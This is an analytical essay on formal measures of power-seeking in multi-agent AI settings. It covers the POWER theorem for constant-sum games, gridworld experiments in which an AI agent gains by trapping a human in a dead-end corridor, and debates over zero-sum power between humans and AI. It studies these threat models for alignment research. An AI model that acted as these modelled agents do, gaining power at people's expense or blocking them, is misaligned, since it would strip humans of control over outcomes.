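Stavrianos and Turner also looked at the opposite extreme, in which all players have identical payoffs. They suspected that total POWER would then equal the sum of each player's best-case POWER, the POWER each would have if everyone else acted as that player wished. This would put games on a spectrum from those where goals conflict and power is scarce to those where goals agree and power is plentiful.

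A simple coordination game shows that identical payoffs don't guarantee the highest total POWER. Two friends who can't contact each other each go to one of two cafés. Both get 2 if they meet at the good café, 1 if they meet at the poor one, and 0 if they miss each other. If each expects the other at the poor café and goes there, they are in a Nash equilibrium, because neither can gain by going to the good café alone. Each then has a POWER of 1, for a total of 2. If both went to the good café, each would have a POWER of 2, for a total of 4.

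In a third equilibrium, each friend goes to the good café with probability ⅓. Each then expects ⅔ from either café, so the total is only 4/3. The friends' goals agree perfectly in all three equilibria, so the difference between a total of 4 and a total of 4/3 comes from how well they coordinate.

The comparison with matching pennies also weakens the proposed spectrum. When both players always choose heads, each has a POWER of 1, the maximum, so total POWER can reach its highest possible value even in a game of pure conflict. The two kinds of game differ only at equilibrium, where total POWER in matching pennies is always 1, but the friends can both gain POWER by moving from the poor café to the good one. How scarcity varies between these extremes depends on how closely the players' goals agree. *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility* (2021), a follow-up post, looks for a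 way to measure that agreement.

### The objection that the theorem is obvious

One reader, adamShimi, found the post underwhelming. He thought it cleanly formalized something he already found obvious, that if one player does better in a zero-sum game, the others are less able to get what they want.

Turner replied that he had not believed the theorem when Stavrianos first proposed it. He had thought that total POWER in a constant-sum game should always be constant, which is false away from equilibrium. He was excited that they could now use a notion of power that mirrors the one in the single-agent results to prove what people expected, that agents with opposed goals eventually gain power at one another's expense.

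After rereading the proof, adamShimi said he had missed the point about holding the other players' strategies fixed, and became somewhat more interested. He still thought that one theorem, which seemed obvious, needed a better explanation of why it mattered.

He was right that the mathematics is elementary. The proof needs little more than the fact that a maximum is at least as large as an average, and the gap it describes was already a standard measure of distance from equilibrium. But the theorem is about what each player could get if the others kept their strategies fixed, whereas the truism he first took it for is about what players actually get. The theorem is mainly useful as a check on the definition. It shows that this way of extending POWER gives the expected answer in one case where the answer is clear, and it exposes the double counting that occurs everywhere else.

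### One move and opposed goals

Since all players move once and at the same time, the model cannot represent an AI that gathers money this year to use next year. The single-agent results are largely about keeping options open for later, so the theorem leaves out much of what made POWER interesting. Stavrianos and Turner planned to extend the definition to games with many moves.

The formula also leaves out the power that comes from committing first. Turner's example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly tears off the steering wheel can force the other to swerve. The formula treats the swerve as a fixed fact that the first driver can take advantage of, so it does not show that the first driver caused it.

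Taken literally, the constant-sum condition limits the theorem to players with one fixed goal each. Stavrianos and Turner require payoffs to add up to the same total for every combination of types and actions. Suppose Ana's type changes while Ben's stays the same. For any given pair of actions, Ben's payoff does not change, because it depends only on his own type. Ana's payoff cannot change either if the total is to stay the same, so her type makes no difference to what she wants. The average over goals that defines POWER therefore has no effect.

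A small repair is to require a constant total only for combinations of types that can occur. The proof still works, and Ana and Ben can have varying goals as long as his is always the opposite of hers. Each then has a POWER of ½, and the total is 1. But the repair does not help if their goals are independent, because they will sometimes both want the brochure soon, and their payoffs then add up to 2 if both rush and 0 if both polish.

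The theorem therefore does not cover an AI whose goals are unrelated to people's goals. Stavrianos hoped for a more general result that would give reason to expect such an AI to compete with humanity for POWER. When a reader asked whether power-scarcity holds in games that are not constant-sum, he answered that this was a conjecture. Because the theorem assumes opposed interests, it is not evidence that the interests of people and AI systems are opposed.

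Even the link between payoffs and an AI's goals is uncertain. Turner has a copy of Stavrianos's post on his own website, and in a note added there he warns that it is a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying goals. His later view is that training rewards shape the computations inside an AI system but do not necessarily become its goals. Two systems trained on exactly opposite rewards might therefore not be playing a constant-sum game.

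## A human's power beside an AI that adapts to them

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, used computer experiments to study cases that the constant-sum theorem does not cover, in which agents make many moves and can have unrelated goals. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals tend to want the same means, such as resources. Their work is part of a series of posts, *Experiments in instrumental convergence*, on whether AI systems that learn faster than people will compete with them by default. In the small worlds they describe, positions that gave the AI more POWER tended to give the human less, even when the two had unrelated goals.

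### Fixing the order of learning

Single-agent POWER uses the value of the agent's best policy. With two agents, the best policy for each depends on what the other does, so the obvious extension would use their values at a Nash equilibrium. But a game can have several equilibria with different POWERs, as the café game does, so this extension would not give a single answer. Stavrianos and Turner avoid the problem by taking the players' strategies as given. Harris and Suo instead fix the order in which the agents learn:

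1. The AI chooses among its available actions at random, with equal chances. The human learns the best policy against this random AI for each goal the human might have.
2. The human's policies are now frozen. The AI learns the best policy against each of them, for each goal the AI might have.
3. Both agents receive a score for how well these policies do on average. The average uses a joint goal distribution, which gives the probability of each pair of human and AI goals.

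The random AI stands for a world in which nobody has built the AI yet. People learn much faster than nature evolves, so nature seems fixed while they learn. A powerful AI might learn so much faster than people that people would seem fixed to it.

The two scores are:

POWER of the human at s = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goal pairs of [V_H(s) − R_H(s)]

POWER of the AI at s = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goal pairs of [V_A(s) − R_A(s)]

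The state s now describes both agents' situations, and both act at the same time. R_H and R_A are their rewards at s. V_H and V_A are the total discounted rewards they can expect from s if the human follows the frozen policy and the AI follows the policy it learned in response.

Although the formulas look alike, the AI's score is the best it could do against this human, while the human's score is what the human gets by carrying on as before. That may be much less than the human could get with the best possible reply to the AI. In Stavrianos and Turner's definition, by contrast, every player's score is what that player would get with a best reply.

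In a one-move example, a gardener plants one of two beds and a robot sets one of two watering times. Each of the four combinations gives the gardener and the robot separate rewards between 0 and 1. The gardener learned while the robot was choosing times at random, so she plants the bed with the higher average reward across the two times. If her rewards are independent and uniform, the expected value of that average is 37/60, or about 0.62. The robot then picks the time that gives it the higher reward for that bed.

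| Robot's goals | Gardener's POWER | Robot's POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Same as hers | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Unrelated to hers | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Opposite to hers | 0.45 | 0.55 |

When the goals are opposite, the scores add up to exactly 1, even though the gardener could often do better by switching beds. Stavrianos and Turner's formula would include that missed gain in her POWER, so the total would be above 1.

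### Two agents on nine cells

The simplest experiment uses a three-by-three grid. On each step, each of the two agents can stay where it is or move up, down, left or right. They can share a cell, so there are 9 × 9 = 81 joint states. Each agent's reward for each joint state is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1.

In the first experiment, the human and the AI always received the same reward at the same moment, so their POWERs had to be equal at every state. The human's POWER still varied with position. It was 0.9139 with the human in the centre and the AI in a corner, and 0.9206 when they swapped places. This small difference makes sense because only the AI has adapted to the other agent, so it makes better use of a good position. This is also a reason to delegate to an AI that shares one's goals.

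When the rewards were unrelated, the human's POWER was highest with the human in the centre and the AI in a corner, and it fell when the AI had more options. The AI's POWER barely depended on where the human was, apparently because the AI could exploit the human's predictable policy almost perfectly. Across the 81 states, the correlation between the two POWERs was about −0.5. Although the agents' final goals are unrelated, the states useful to one tend to be less useful to the other. Harris and Suo call this pattern *instrumental misalignment by default*.

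The agents conflict even though they can pass through each other, because rewards depend on their joint state. The human might get 0.9 for being in the top left cell while the AI is in the bottom right, but only 0.2 for the same cell once the AI has moved one step. Every move by the AI therefore changes the human's reward for every cell they could go to.

If each agent's rewards depended only on its own cell, neither agent's POWER would depend on where the other was, and the correlation across all 81 states would be zero. So in this experiment, the conflict comes entirely from giving each agent goals about the other's position. Some real goals are about another agent's position, such as wanting an AI kept away from a power station's controls, but many are not.

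### How much agreement is enough

The researchers also tested goals between unrelated and identical. They gave the AI the human's exact rewards with probability β and unrelated rewards otherwise, which makes β the correlation between the two agents' rewards. The correlation between the agents' POWERs stayed negative until β reached about 0.2. The researchers concluded that the human must make a real effort to align the AI just to reach a neutral relationship.

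The figure of 0.2 depends heavily on this way of mixing goals, as they acknowledge. Under their scheme, each agent's POWER at a state is a weighted average of its values in the two extreme cases:

POWER at β = β × POWER with identical goals + (1 − β) × POWER with unrelated goals

At β = 0.2, the AI has unrelated goals in four cases out of five, and in those cases the human is exactly as badly off as before. The correlation reaches zero only because the average includes the fifth case, in which the AI has the same goals as the human. The result therefore doesn't mean that an AI that partly shares a person's goals stops competing with them once the agreement reaches 0.2. To study that, one could give the AI a blend of the human's rewards and unrelated ones in every case. The reward correlation could be the same, but the AI would follow different policies and the threshold could be different.

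The researchers also reject reward correlation as a practical measure of alignment, because an AI's favourite outcomes could be the human's least favourite even when the correlation is high. Suppose a person and an AI each score a hundred outcomes. They give identical scores, from 1 to 99, to 99 of the outcomes, but the AI gives the last one 100 and the person gives it 0. The correlation is 0.94, yet an AI that could choose freely would bring about the person's worst outcome.

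"By default" also needs care, because it refers to the unrelated goals that the researchers chose for the model, not to the goals that training usually produces. Thorstad discusses developers who reward an AI for a proxy that can differ from what they care about. In one of his examples, an agent in a setting with plenty of keys collected the keys and ignored the chests. The agent failed, but the goal it pursued was still related to the intended one.

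### A maze in which one agent can block the other

The larger experiment uses a maze of 31 open cells on a seven-by-seven grid, and the agents' goals are always unrelated. In one version, the agents can share a cell, so there are 31 × 31 = 961 joint states. In a second version, they cannot, so one agent can block the other, and there are 31 × 30 = 930 joint states.

Harris and Suo tested both versions with short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) and far-sighted ones (γ = 0.99). The next step's reward makes up 90% of the weight in POWER when γ = 0.1, while rewards more than 69 steps away make up about half when γ = 0.99.

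| Correlation between the two POWERs | Agents can share a cell | Agents can block each other |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Short-sighted agents were less in conflict when they could not share a cell. Consider two states with the human in the same position. In one, the AI is beside the human in a corridor, and in the other it is further away at a junction, where it has more options. When the agents could share a cell, the human's POWER was 0.680 with the AI in the corridor and 0.653 with it at the junction. When they could not, the AI in the corridor blocked the human, and the figures became 0.640 and 0.651. Being next to each other also lowered the AI's POWER, so both agents did better apart, which made the correlation less negative.

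When both agents were far-sighted, blocking made the conflict worse. The maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right corner. The human's POWER was low inside it when the AI was close enough to block the exit, and the AI's POWER was highest in those same states. In the clearest example, the AI was still two steps from the blocking position. Blocking the exit would also restrict the AI's own movements, so the AI gained more from having the option than from using it.

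Trapping the human is useful to an AI with unrelated goals partly because the AI's rewards depend on the joint state, and the AI has more control over that state if the human can't leave the corridor. If its rewards depended only on its own cell, trapping the human would help mainly by keeping the human out of its way.

The corridor is an example of Turner and colleagues' conjecture that very patient agents will tend to gain at others' expense. When the researchers varied the discount rate, signs of the blocking option appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9, though they did not publish those data. But patience did not increase conflict overall. The far-sighted pair had a weaker negative correlation than the other pair when the agents could share a cell, and the same correlation when they could not. This is a little surprising, because in earlier single-agent experiments in the series,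 a far-sighted agent's POWER was concentrated in a few central positions, which suggested that two such agents might compete for them.

Harris and Suo ran hundreds of experiments but describe only a handful, and they call their results existence proofs based on anecdotal examples. They think misalignment by default is fairly robust, but would welcome evidence that it isn't. They also want tests with other kinds of rewards, since real rewards are often sparse, with a few outcomes worth far more than the rest.

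### What the correlation leaves out

A correlation across states doesn't measure how much POWER anyone loses. For the same rise in the AI's POWER, a fall in the human's POWER from 0.68 to 0.65 and a fall from 0.68 to 0.08 both give a correlation of −1. In the corridor and junction comparison with shared cells, the human's POWER was only about 4% lower when the AI was at the junction.

The human's POWER and the AI's can even be perfectly negatively correlated when the AI's pursuit of its goals leaves the human no worse off. Suppose the gardener's robot has goals unrelated to hers and, in one state, only one watering time available. The gardener can then pick the better bed, which gives her a POWER of 2/3, while the robot has no choice and gets 1/2. In a second state, the robot has two times available. Its POWER is now 2/3 and hers is 37/60, so the correlation across the two states is −1.

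But the gardener's POWER in the second state would also be 37/60 if the robot still picked times at random. She loses 1/20 because she has to plant without knowing which time the robot will choose, and the loss is the same whether or not the robot is pursuing a goal. The same effect could explain part of the negative correlation in the grids. An AI in the centre can go to more places than one in a corner, which makes the human's situation less predictable even if the AI has no goal.

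One could separate the two effects by calculating the human's POWER at each state beside the original random AI and subtracting the human's POWER beside the trained one. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison, measuring how much empowerment a bystander loses when a trained AI assistant replaces one that acts at random. A correlation has no such baseline, so it cannot show whether the AI has disempowered anyone.

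A single correlation can also hide conflict in particular situations. The gridworld researchers give the example of two friends playing the building game Minecraft. They may benefit from each other's work in most situations, so their POWERs are positively correlated overall, but only one of them can mine a given block of gold.

### A human who never adapts

The most important assumption is that the human's policy stays frozen. In the garden, the gardener's whole loss comes from this assumption. If she could find out which watering time the robot had chosen and switch beds when that was better for her, her POWER would return to 2/3. The robot might then change its watering time, and she might switch again. The two could end up at any of several equilibria or never settle, which is the problem that freezing her policy was meant to avoid.

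The argument from learning speed supports only part of this assumption. If an AI learns in an hour what takes people years, we can reasonably hold people's behaviour fixed during that hour. But the human's policy also stays fixed for every later step that counts towards the scores, which with γ = 0.99 includes rewards hundreds of steps away. A slow learner would eventually stop walking into the corridor where the AI can trap them, but this human never does. In reply to a reader, the researchers agreed that their setting usefully models the limiting case, but not the transition to it.

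The two agents also know very different things. The AI trains separately against each frozen human policy, so in effect it knows what the human will do in every state. The human learns without considering that a capable AI might exist, whereas real people who expect one can prepare for it.

Game theorists use a similar sequence, called *level-k reasoning*, to model people who think only a few steps ahead. *CHBench* (2025) describes a level-0 player who acts at random and players at higher levels who each make the best reply to the level below, apart from occasional mistakes. The human in the gridworlds is in effect at level 1 and the AI at level 2. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) trains AI players of a cooperative card game in the same way, starting with a best reply to random play.

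Research on level-k reasoning supports the decision not to assume an equilibrium, but suggests that assuming level 1 underestimates people. *Reinforcement Learning with Iterative Reasoning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (2020) cites earlier findings that level-2 or level-3 reasoning approximates human behaviour better than a Nash equilibrium does. The AI's advantage may also depend on the human staying at level 1. According to *Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments based on cognitive hierarchy theory* (2019), an agent that reasons at one fixed level may do badly against anyone who isn't one level below it.

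The results also depend on which AI the human learned from. Harris and Suo start with a random AI. In early tests that started with a predictable AI instead, the human usually became easier for the trained AI to exploit. They published no figures for these tests, but the pattern suggests that some of the weakness comes from the human's own training.

Later work also fixes people's behaviour first. Yang and colleagues hold human policies fixed, note that real people may adapt, and leave that case to future work. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) instead assume that the person expects, and plans for, the worst action the robot might take, apart from any it has committed itself not to take. They then score the person's power under the robot's actual policy. As in the gridworlds, settling the human's behaviour first avoids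 having to choose among equilibria.

A gardener who planned this way would choose the bed whose worse watering time was better. This caution would lower her average from 37/60 to 36/60 if the robot's goals were unrelated to hers, and raise it from 27/60 to 28/60 if they were opposite. Heitzig and Potham choose this assumption because it gives their robot, which aims to increase human power, a reason to make commitments that people can rely on, not because it is realistic. If the robot commits itself to watering in the morning, the gardener can plant the bed that does better with morning watering, and her average rises to 2/3.

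## Zero-sum and positive-sum gains in power

In Harris and Suo's gridworlds, positions that gave the AI more POWER tended to give the human less. People often call such a conflict zero-sum, but they may mean a fixed total of the players' payoffs, their resources, their ability to reach their goals, or their shares of influence. One of these totals can stay fixed while another grows. In an expanding economy, for example, total resources rise while the shares still add up to 100%.

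### Payoffs, resources, abilities and shares

Game theorists apply "zero-sum" to payoffs, which represent how strongly each player prefers one outcome to another. Each player's scale is arbitrary. If we multiply all of Even's payoffs in matching pennies by 100, both players' preferences stay the same, but their payoffs no longer add up to the same total in every outcome. For this reason, *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer* recommends the term "completely adversarial" for games in which no result is better for one player without being worse for another. *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser, 2024) proves that if two players rank all results in opposite orders, including gambles between outcomes, some choice of scales makes their payoffs add up to zero. The constant-sum theorem about total POWER likewise needs scales on which the payoffs add up to a constant.

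The condition about gambles matters when players divide a fixed stock of resources. Suppose two farmers share 100 litres of water a day, and each values water at the square root of the litres received. Every litre one farmer gains comes from the other, so they rank any two divisions in opposite order. But tossing a coin for the whole supply gives each an average payoff of ½ × 10 = 5, while an even split gives each about 7.1. Both farmers prefer the even split to the coin toss, so no rescaling of their payoffs makes the game zero-sum, even though the water is limited.

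Even when the total is constant, the payoffs of three or more players cannot all be opposed to one another (*Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, 2020). If B and C each gain whenever A loses, then B and C gain together.

Abilities such as POWER generally have no fixed total. If the tenant in the earlier example shares the kitchen with the robot and doesn't mind sharing, the robot's POWER rises and the tenant loses nothing. The total also depends on how one adds up abilities. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes a measure of humanity's total power that rises whenever power moves from a more powerful person to a less powerful one, so a pure transfer can be positive-sum on that measure.

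Shares are different because each share is one player's amount divided by the total, so they always add up to one. If one country doubles its army, its neighbour's share of the region's soldiers falls even though the neighbour has lost no soldiers. Defining power as a share therefore makes it zero-sum by arithmetic, whether or not anyone can do less than before.

Calling a change positive-sum or negative-sum also requires a baseline. A comment on *"Zero Sum" is a misnomer* gives the example of two people who arm-wrestle for a candy bar. The match is zero-sum if they would otherwise have divided the bar, positive-sum if they would otherwise have had none, and negative-sum if each would otherwise have had one.

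### The dispute between Mills and Parsons

Sociologists had a version of this argument in the 1950s. C. Wright Mills argued in *The Power Elite* (1956) that real power in the United States was passing to a small, privileged and irresponsible class. Talcott Parsons replied in *The Distribution of Power in American Society* (1957) that Mills had a "zero-sum" concept of power, in which one group gets what it wants only by preventing another from doing so. Parsons thought that power resembles wealth, which a society has to produce before anyone can divide it. He defined power as a society's capacity to mobilise resources for goals the public has committed to.

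*Is Power Zero-Sum or Variable-Sum?* (Read 2012) explains how Parsons developed the comparison in 1963. Depositors trust a bank with their savings, and the bank lends the money to firms whose investments enlarge the economy. Similarly, citizens accept new obligations to a government, which can then do things that nobody could do before. Parsons's example was the New Deal. The process can also reverse, as in a run on a bank, and Parsons thought McCarthyism had destroyed power this way by undermining trust. When a political system merely carries on its routines, nobody creates new power, and one group's gain is another's loss. Parsons could therefore treat the zero-sum case as a special case of a more general theory.

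The zero-sum label fits only part of what Mills believed. In *The Structure of Power in American Society*, he says the basic problem of power is who takes part in decisions about social arrangements. He adds that some events are beyond human decision, and that people sometimes fail to make decisions they could have made. The amount of power in a society can therefore vary, since people could start to decide matters they had left to chance.

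Even if Parsons's theory were true, it would not refute Mills's main claim. Read points out that an elite could gain power while the society as a whole, and most people in it, lost power. Parsons also doesn't explain who receives the power that a society creates. Read compares him to an economist who can track a country's GDP but says nothing about median household income. The sociologist Michael Mann used Parsons's theory to describe the first states, which arose around 3000 BC. He thought that these states created enormous collective power but that most of their inhabitants fared badly, trapped in relationships they could no longer leave. *'Power' in the Recent Writings of Talcott Parsons* (1968), a critique from the time, judges Parsons's treatment at least as partisan as the view he wanted to replace.

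Read favours a variable-sum theory, but he identifies cases where the zero-sum description is right. Some goals, such as glory and status, require somebody else's defeat. War also has a zero-sum logic. Once two sides are fighting, whatever helps one hurts the other, and they find it hard to act on the interests they still share. Realist scholars of international relations extend this logic to peacetime. Robert Gilpin holds that two states may both grow richer but that only their relative positions matter politically, and John Mearsheimer writes that states try to maximise their share of world power. Read replies that this makes peacetime power depend on who would win a future war, which needs its own argument.

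Read's most promising case of shared gains is democratic competition, where he draws on the political theorist Mark Haugaard. The loser of a fair election keeps the ability to win the next one, while the loser of a violent struggle may stay subordinate permanently. Both sides therefore have more power over time than they would without democratic rules. Read adds that the argument fails when the same group always loses.

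He also does not count a rise in total power as positive-sum if very few people gain and everyone else loses. But he thinks requiring every person to gain would rule out every reform, and he leaves open where to draw the line between those extremes.

### When the human has more resources and a smaller share

One change can be both a gain and a loss. For example, a human holds 60 units of resources and an AI holds 40. After rapid growth, the human holds 90 and the AI holds 910. The human's resources have risen by half, but their share of the total has fallen from 60% to 9%.

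Some goals depend only on the human's own resources. Suppose each of these goals is a project that needs some amount of resources, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 units. The human has enough for 60% of these projects before the growth and 90% afterwards. Other goals depend on a contest, such as a dispute over what to do with a valley, which each side wins with a probability equal to its share of the resources. The human's chance of winning falls from 60% to 9% after the growth.

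Let w be the weight that the goal distribution gives to contested goals. The human's average chance of success is 0.6 before the growth, whatever the weight. Afterwards it is:

0.9 × (1 − w) + 0.09 × w = 0.9 − 0.81w

The AI starts at 0.4 for both kinds of goal. It ends at 1 for projects and 0.91 for contests, so it gains at every weight.

| Weight on contested goals | Human after growth (0.6 before) | AI after growth (0.4 before) | Total (1 before) |
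|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.900 | 1.000 | 1.900 |
| 20% | 0.738 | 0.982 | 1.720 |
| 50% | 0.495 | 0.955 | 1.450 |
| 100% | 0.090 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The human breaks even when contested goals have a weight of 10/27, or about 37%. At a weight of 50%, the total rises from 1 to 1.45 but the human ends up worse off, so a positive-sum change doesn't always benefit both sides.

The break-even weight depends on how much the extra resources help. If projects could require up to 1,000 units, the human would go from having enough for 6% of them to having enough for 9%, and a weight of about 6% on contests would cancel this gain. If no project required more than 60 units, the human would already have enough for any of them, and any weight on contests would mean a net loss.

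The break-even weight also depends on how the contest works. If the side with more resources always won, the human would go from certain victory to certain defeat, and the break-even weight would fall to 23%. But a human who loses still gets the preferred outcome if the AI wants it too. Suppose each contest has two possible outcomes and the AI is equally likely to favour either. The human's chance of getting the preferred outcome then falls from 0.6 + 0.4 × ½ = 0.8 to 0.09 + 0.91 × ½ = 0.545, and the break-even weight rises to 54%. If the AI and the human always wanted the same outcome, the human would lose nothing in the contests.

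No formula determines the right weight, and a goal can shift from one kind toward the other. Growing food becomes partly a contest if the AI bids for the same farmland, even though it seems to depend only on one's own resources. If the AI's bidding doubled the price of land, the human's 90 units would buy only as much land as 45 did before.

### Measuring how far interests agree

The constant-sum theorem covers only players who are completely opposed, so *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility* looks for a number that measures how aligned the players are in any game. The aim is to relate that number to the scarcity of POWER.

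One candidate is the sum of the players' payoffs, and another is their covariance, which is positive when the payoffs tend to rise and fall together. The post tests both on matching pennies and the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a version of the dilemma that fits the post's calculations, two prisoners get −1 each if both stay silent and −2 each if both betray. If only one betrays, that prisoner gets 0 and the other gets −3. The sum of payoffs is −4 plus the number who stay silent, so it rises with cooperation. The covariance is −1 if each prisoner tosses a coin, but 0 whenever both act predictably, because their payoffs are then constant.

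A further proposal compares three totals:

total payoff attained ≤ best possible total ≤ sum of each player's individual best

The first inequality holds because no outcome can have a higher total than the best one, and the second holds because no player can get more than their individual best, even at that outcome. The post attributes the gap between the first two totals to poor coordination and the gap between the last two to misalignment. In the table, a win at matching pennies is worth 1 and a loss is worth 0.

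| Game and play | Total attained | Best possible total | Sum of individual bests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two friends at the poor café | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Matching pennies, any play | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, both betray | −4 | −2 | 0 |

The friends lose out only because they coordinate badly. The players of matching pennies lose out only because their interests conflict, and the prisoners have both problems. The proposed measure of alignment, α, is the highest total the players can get together minus the sum of the most each player could get in any outcome, so it is never positive. It is 0 for the friends, −1 for matching pennies and −2 for the prisoners.

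These figures depend on the arbitrary scales of the payoffs. If a loss at matching pennies counts as −1, as in the post, α is −2, the same as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though only the prisoners could both do better. The post calls this match a coincidence of the chosen reward sizes. It also notes that adding one implausible but hugely beneficial outcome, such as a lottery win, can change α drastically.

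Even on a fixed scale, α can make a dangerous disagreement look small. In the earlier example of a person and an AI whose scores differ on only one of a hundred outcomes, the highest possible combined score is 198 and their individual best scores add up to 199. So α is only −1, even though the AI's favourite outcome is the person's worst.

The post establishes the two inequalities and the conditions under which they become equalities. The best possible total equals the sum of individual bests exactly when one outcome is best for everybody. This is true whenever players have identical payoffs, but it can also be true when their payoffs differ. For the total attained to always equal the best possible total, the payoffs must have a constant sum.

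If each player has one fixed goal, these definitions imply a limited link to POWER. At a Nash equilibrium, each player's POWER equals their expected payoff, so total POWER cannot exceed the highest possible total payoff. It therefore falls short of the sum of the players' individual best payoffs by at least the size of α. But this limit doesn't imply that one player's gain in POWER reduces another's. The claim that POWER becomes scarcer as alignment falls is still a conjecture, and the post lists how to measure alignment and how alignment relates to scarcity as open questions.

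Researchers have also separated agreement from conflict in a different way. According to *Pointwise Convergence in Games with Conflicting Interest* (2025), earlier work showed that every game of this kind splits uniquely into a "potential" part, in which interests are aligned, and a "harmonic" part, in which they are opposed. Here, "aligned" refers to the players' incentives to switch actions. The Prisoner's Dilemma above has only a potential part, because a prisoner who switches to betrayal always gains 1 and always adds 1 to the number of betrayers, so that number tracks both players' incentives. But each betrayal also lowers the other prisoner's payoff by 2. The split is useful for studying how players learn, but would be a poor guide to whether one player's gain harms another.

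### What makes gains shared or opposed

Agreement matters less when each side can pursue its goals with resources the other doesn't need. Gains are easier to share if each side cares only about its own situation, if the AI wants only a limited amount, and if growth can increase the supply of what both sides want. The two sides' gains conflict if each wants to come out ahead of the other, or if both want more of something in fixed supply.

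*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) also considers whether each side needs the other. In its model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources, and the AI may produce less without human help. Humans need a share large enough to be as well off as before AI. Under the formula Mohseni uses for calculations, that share is 1/s if AI makes resources s times as productive in human hands, or a tenth when s = 10.

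An AI that doesn't care about people, and that loses nothing if bargaining fails, will give up at most the fraction of its output that it would lose without their help. If that fraction is 30%, an agreement can leave both sides better off, provided that maintaining human labour and institutions takes less than 30% of the resources. If the fraction is 5% and maintaining them takes more than that, no such agreement exists. Growth lowers the share that humans need, but once the AI no longer needs their help, giving them any share is a loss to it. The AI's output per unit of resources doesn't affect whether an agreement is possible, because higher output raises what it gains from cooperation and what it could make alone in the same proportion.

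Humans can also have leverage if they can inflict losses on the AI. The model measures these losses as a fraction of what the AI could produce, so a loss of a fixed size matters less as the AI becomes more productive. People who supply something the AI needs can charge for it only if the AI can't get the same thing elsewhere. If several identical groups offer it, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal.

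If people have no leverage, what they get depends on the AI's goals. Mohseni calculates how much weight the AI must give to human payoffs if it has all the bargaining power. The weight is about 0.73 if the AI is as productive with resources as people are, and about 0.96 if it is ten times as productive. These figures depend on his choice of units, but the weight approaches 1 if the AI's use for extra resources keeps outgrowing people's. It stays below a fixed limit if human productivity keeps pace or if the AI's goals can be satisfied. Mohseni also accepts that humans keep what they had if the AI can get everything it wants without taking anything of theirs. His model shows which conditions matter, but not whether people will lose out in practice, because he assumes that AI will come to depend less on them.

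The model measures how well off people are, not how much power they have. Read observes that feeding slaves well does not give them much power. Similarly, an AI that cares about people might leave them richer but with no way to keep their share if it changes its mind. Mohseni recognises part of this problem in an additional result, which shows that people who value being able to correct the AI are better off than before only if it cares enough to accept correction.

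## Power that an agent holds for a principal

When an AI acts for a principal, its abilities could count as its own power, the principal's, or both. The choice matters because the same abilities can leave the principal better or worse off.

Suppose Nora owns a field. On her own, she can turn it permanently into an orchard or a meadow. She could instead hand the field to an AI that has earth-moving machinery and can make an orchard, a meadow or a lake. Her reward for each outcome is an independent, uniform draw from 0 to 1, and we score the AI with rewards of the same kind. Nora's score on her own is therefore 2/3, and the AI's POWER is 3/4.

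If the AI's goal follows hers, it brings about whichever of the three outcomes she likes best, and her score rises to 3/4. If its goal is independent of hers, she averages 1/2, like the resident of the valley. If it ranks the outcomes in the opposite order, she always gets her least favourite, which is worth 1/4 on average.

| Who decides | AI's POWER | Nora's score |
|---|---|---|
| Nora, with the AI off | – | 2/3 |
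| AI whose goal follows hers | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| AI with an independent goal | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| AI with the opposite ranking | 3/4 | 1/4 |

When Nora is unsure whether the AI's goal follows hers or is independent, she should hand over the field only if the chance that it follows hers is above 2/3, because she gains 1/12 if it does and loses 1/6 if it doesn't. The threshold is lower for a more capable AI. If the AI could choose among nine outcomes, a chance of 42% would be enough. But the threshold never falls below 1/3, because her score can't exceed 1 however many outcomes the AI can choose among.

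### Whose score to count

A measure that credits only the AI gives a score of 3/4 in every row where the AI decides. That score correctly describes the AI's options, but it misses the variation in Nora's score, which ranges from 1/4 to 3/4 in those rows.

An account that lists only Nora's power would leave out the AI, which could take that power away. Her 3/4 differs from the 2/3 she had before because the AI now makes the choice, and she has the extra 1/12 only while it cooperates. Crediting her alone still seems natural when the AI's goal follows hers, just as people say that a landowner built a lake even if contractors did all the digging.

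Crediting both Nora and the AI and adding their scores gives 3/2, although there is still only one field and one decision to make about it. If the AI passed the job to a second AI with the same goal, the total would rise to 9/4. Unlike the two players in matching pennies, whose scores could not be achieved together, Nora and her AIs can all get what they want at once. But the total still grows with the number of intermediaries, even when nobody can do anything new.

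Dividing the credit would avoid this, but it would measure the AI's contribution rather than its power. Nora would get the 2/3 she could have had anyway and the AI would get the 1/12 it adds, for a total of 3/4. As a measure of power, 1/12 would be very misleading for an AI that could reduce her average to 1/4.

It seems best to score the AI and Nora separately, and to compare Nora's score with the one she would get if the AI were off. Even then, Nora could score 3/4 with either of two very different AIs.

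### Following a goal and happening to share it

Suppose Nora owns a field and wants a lake there. One AI asks her what she wants and makes it. Another always makes a lake, whoever owns the field. Both share her goal and will give her the lake.

We can tell the two AIs apart by changing Nora's goal while holding each AI's policy fixed. A fixed policy can still lead to different actions when Nora gives different orders. If she now prefers an orchard, the AI that asks plants one, and the AI that always makes a lake digs a lake. Averaged over all the goals she might have, her score is 3/4 with the first AI and 1/2 with the second.

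The test shows a limit of Harris and Suo's gridworld experiment with identical goals. They trained a new AI for each human goal, so the human's POWER is an average over many AIs. None of these AIs had to find out what the human wanted. If we kept one AI and changed the human's goal, the AI would keep pursuing the old goal. It might react to the human's movements, but only as a means to that goal.

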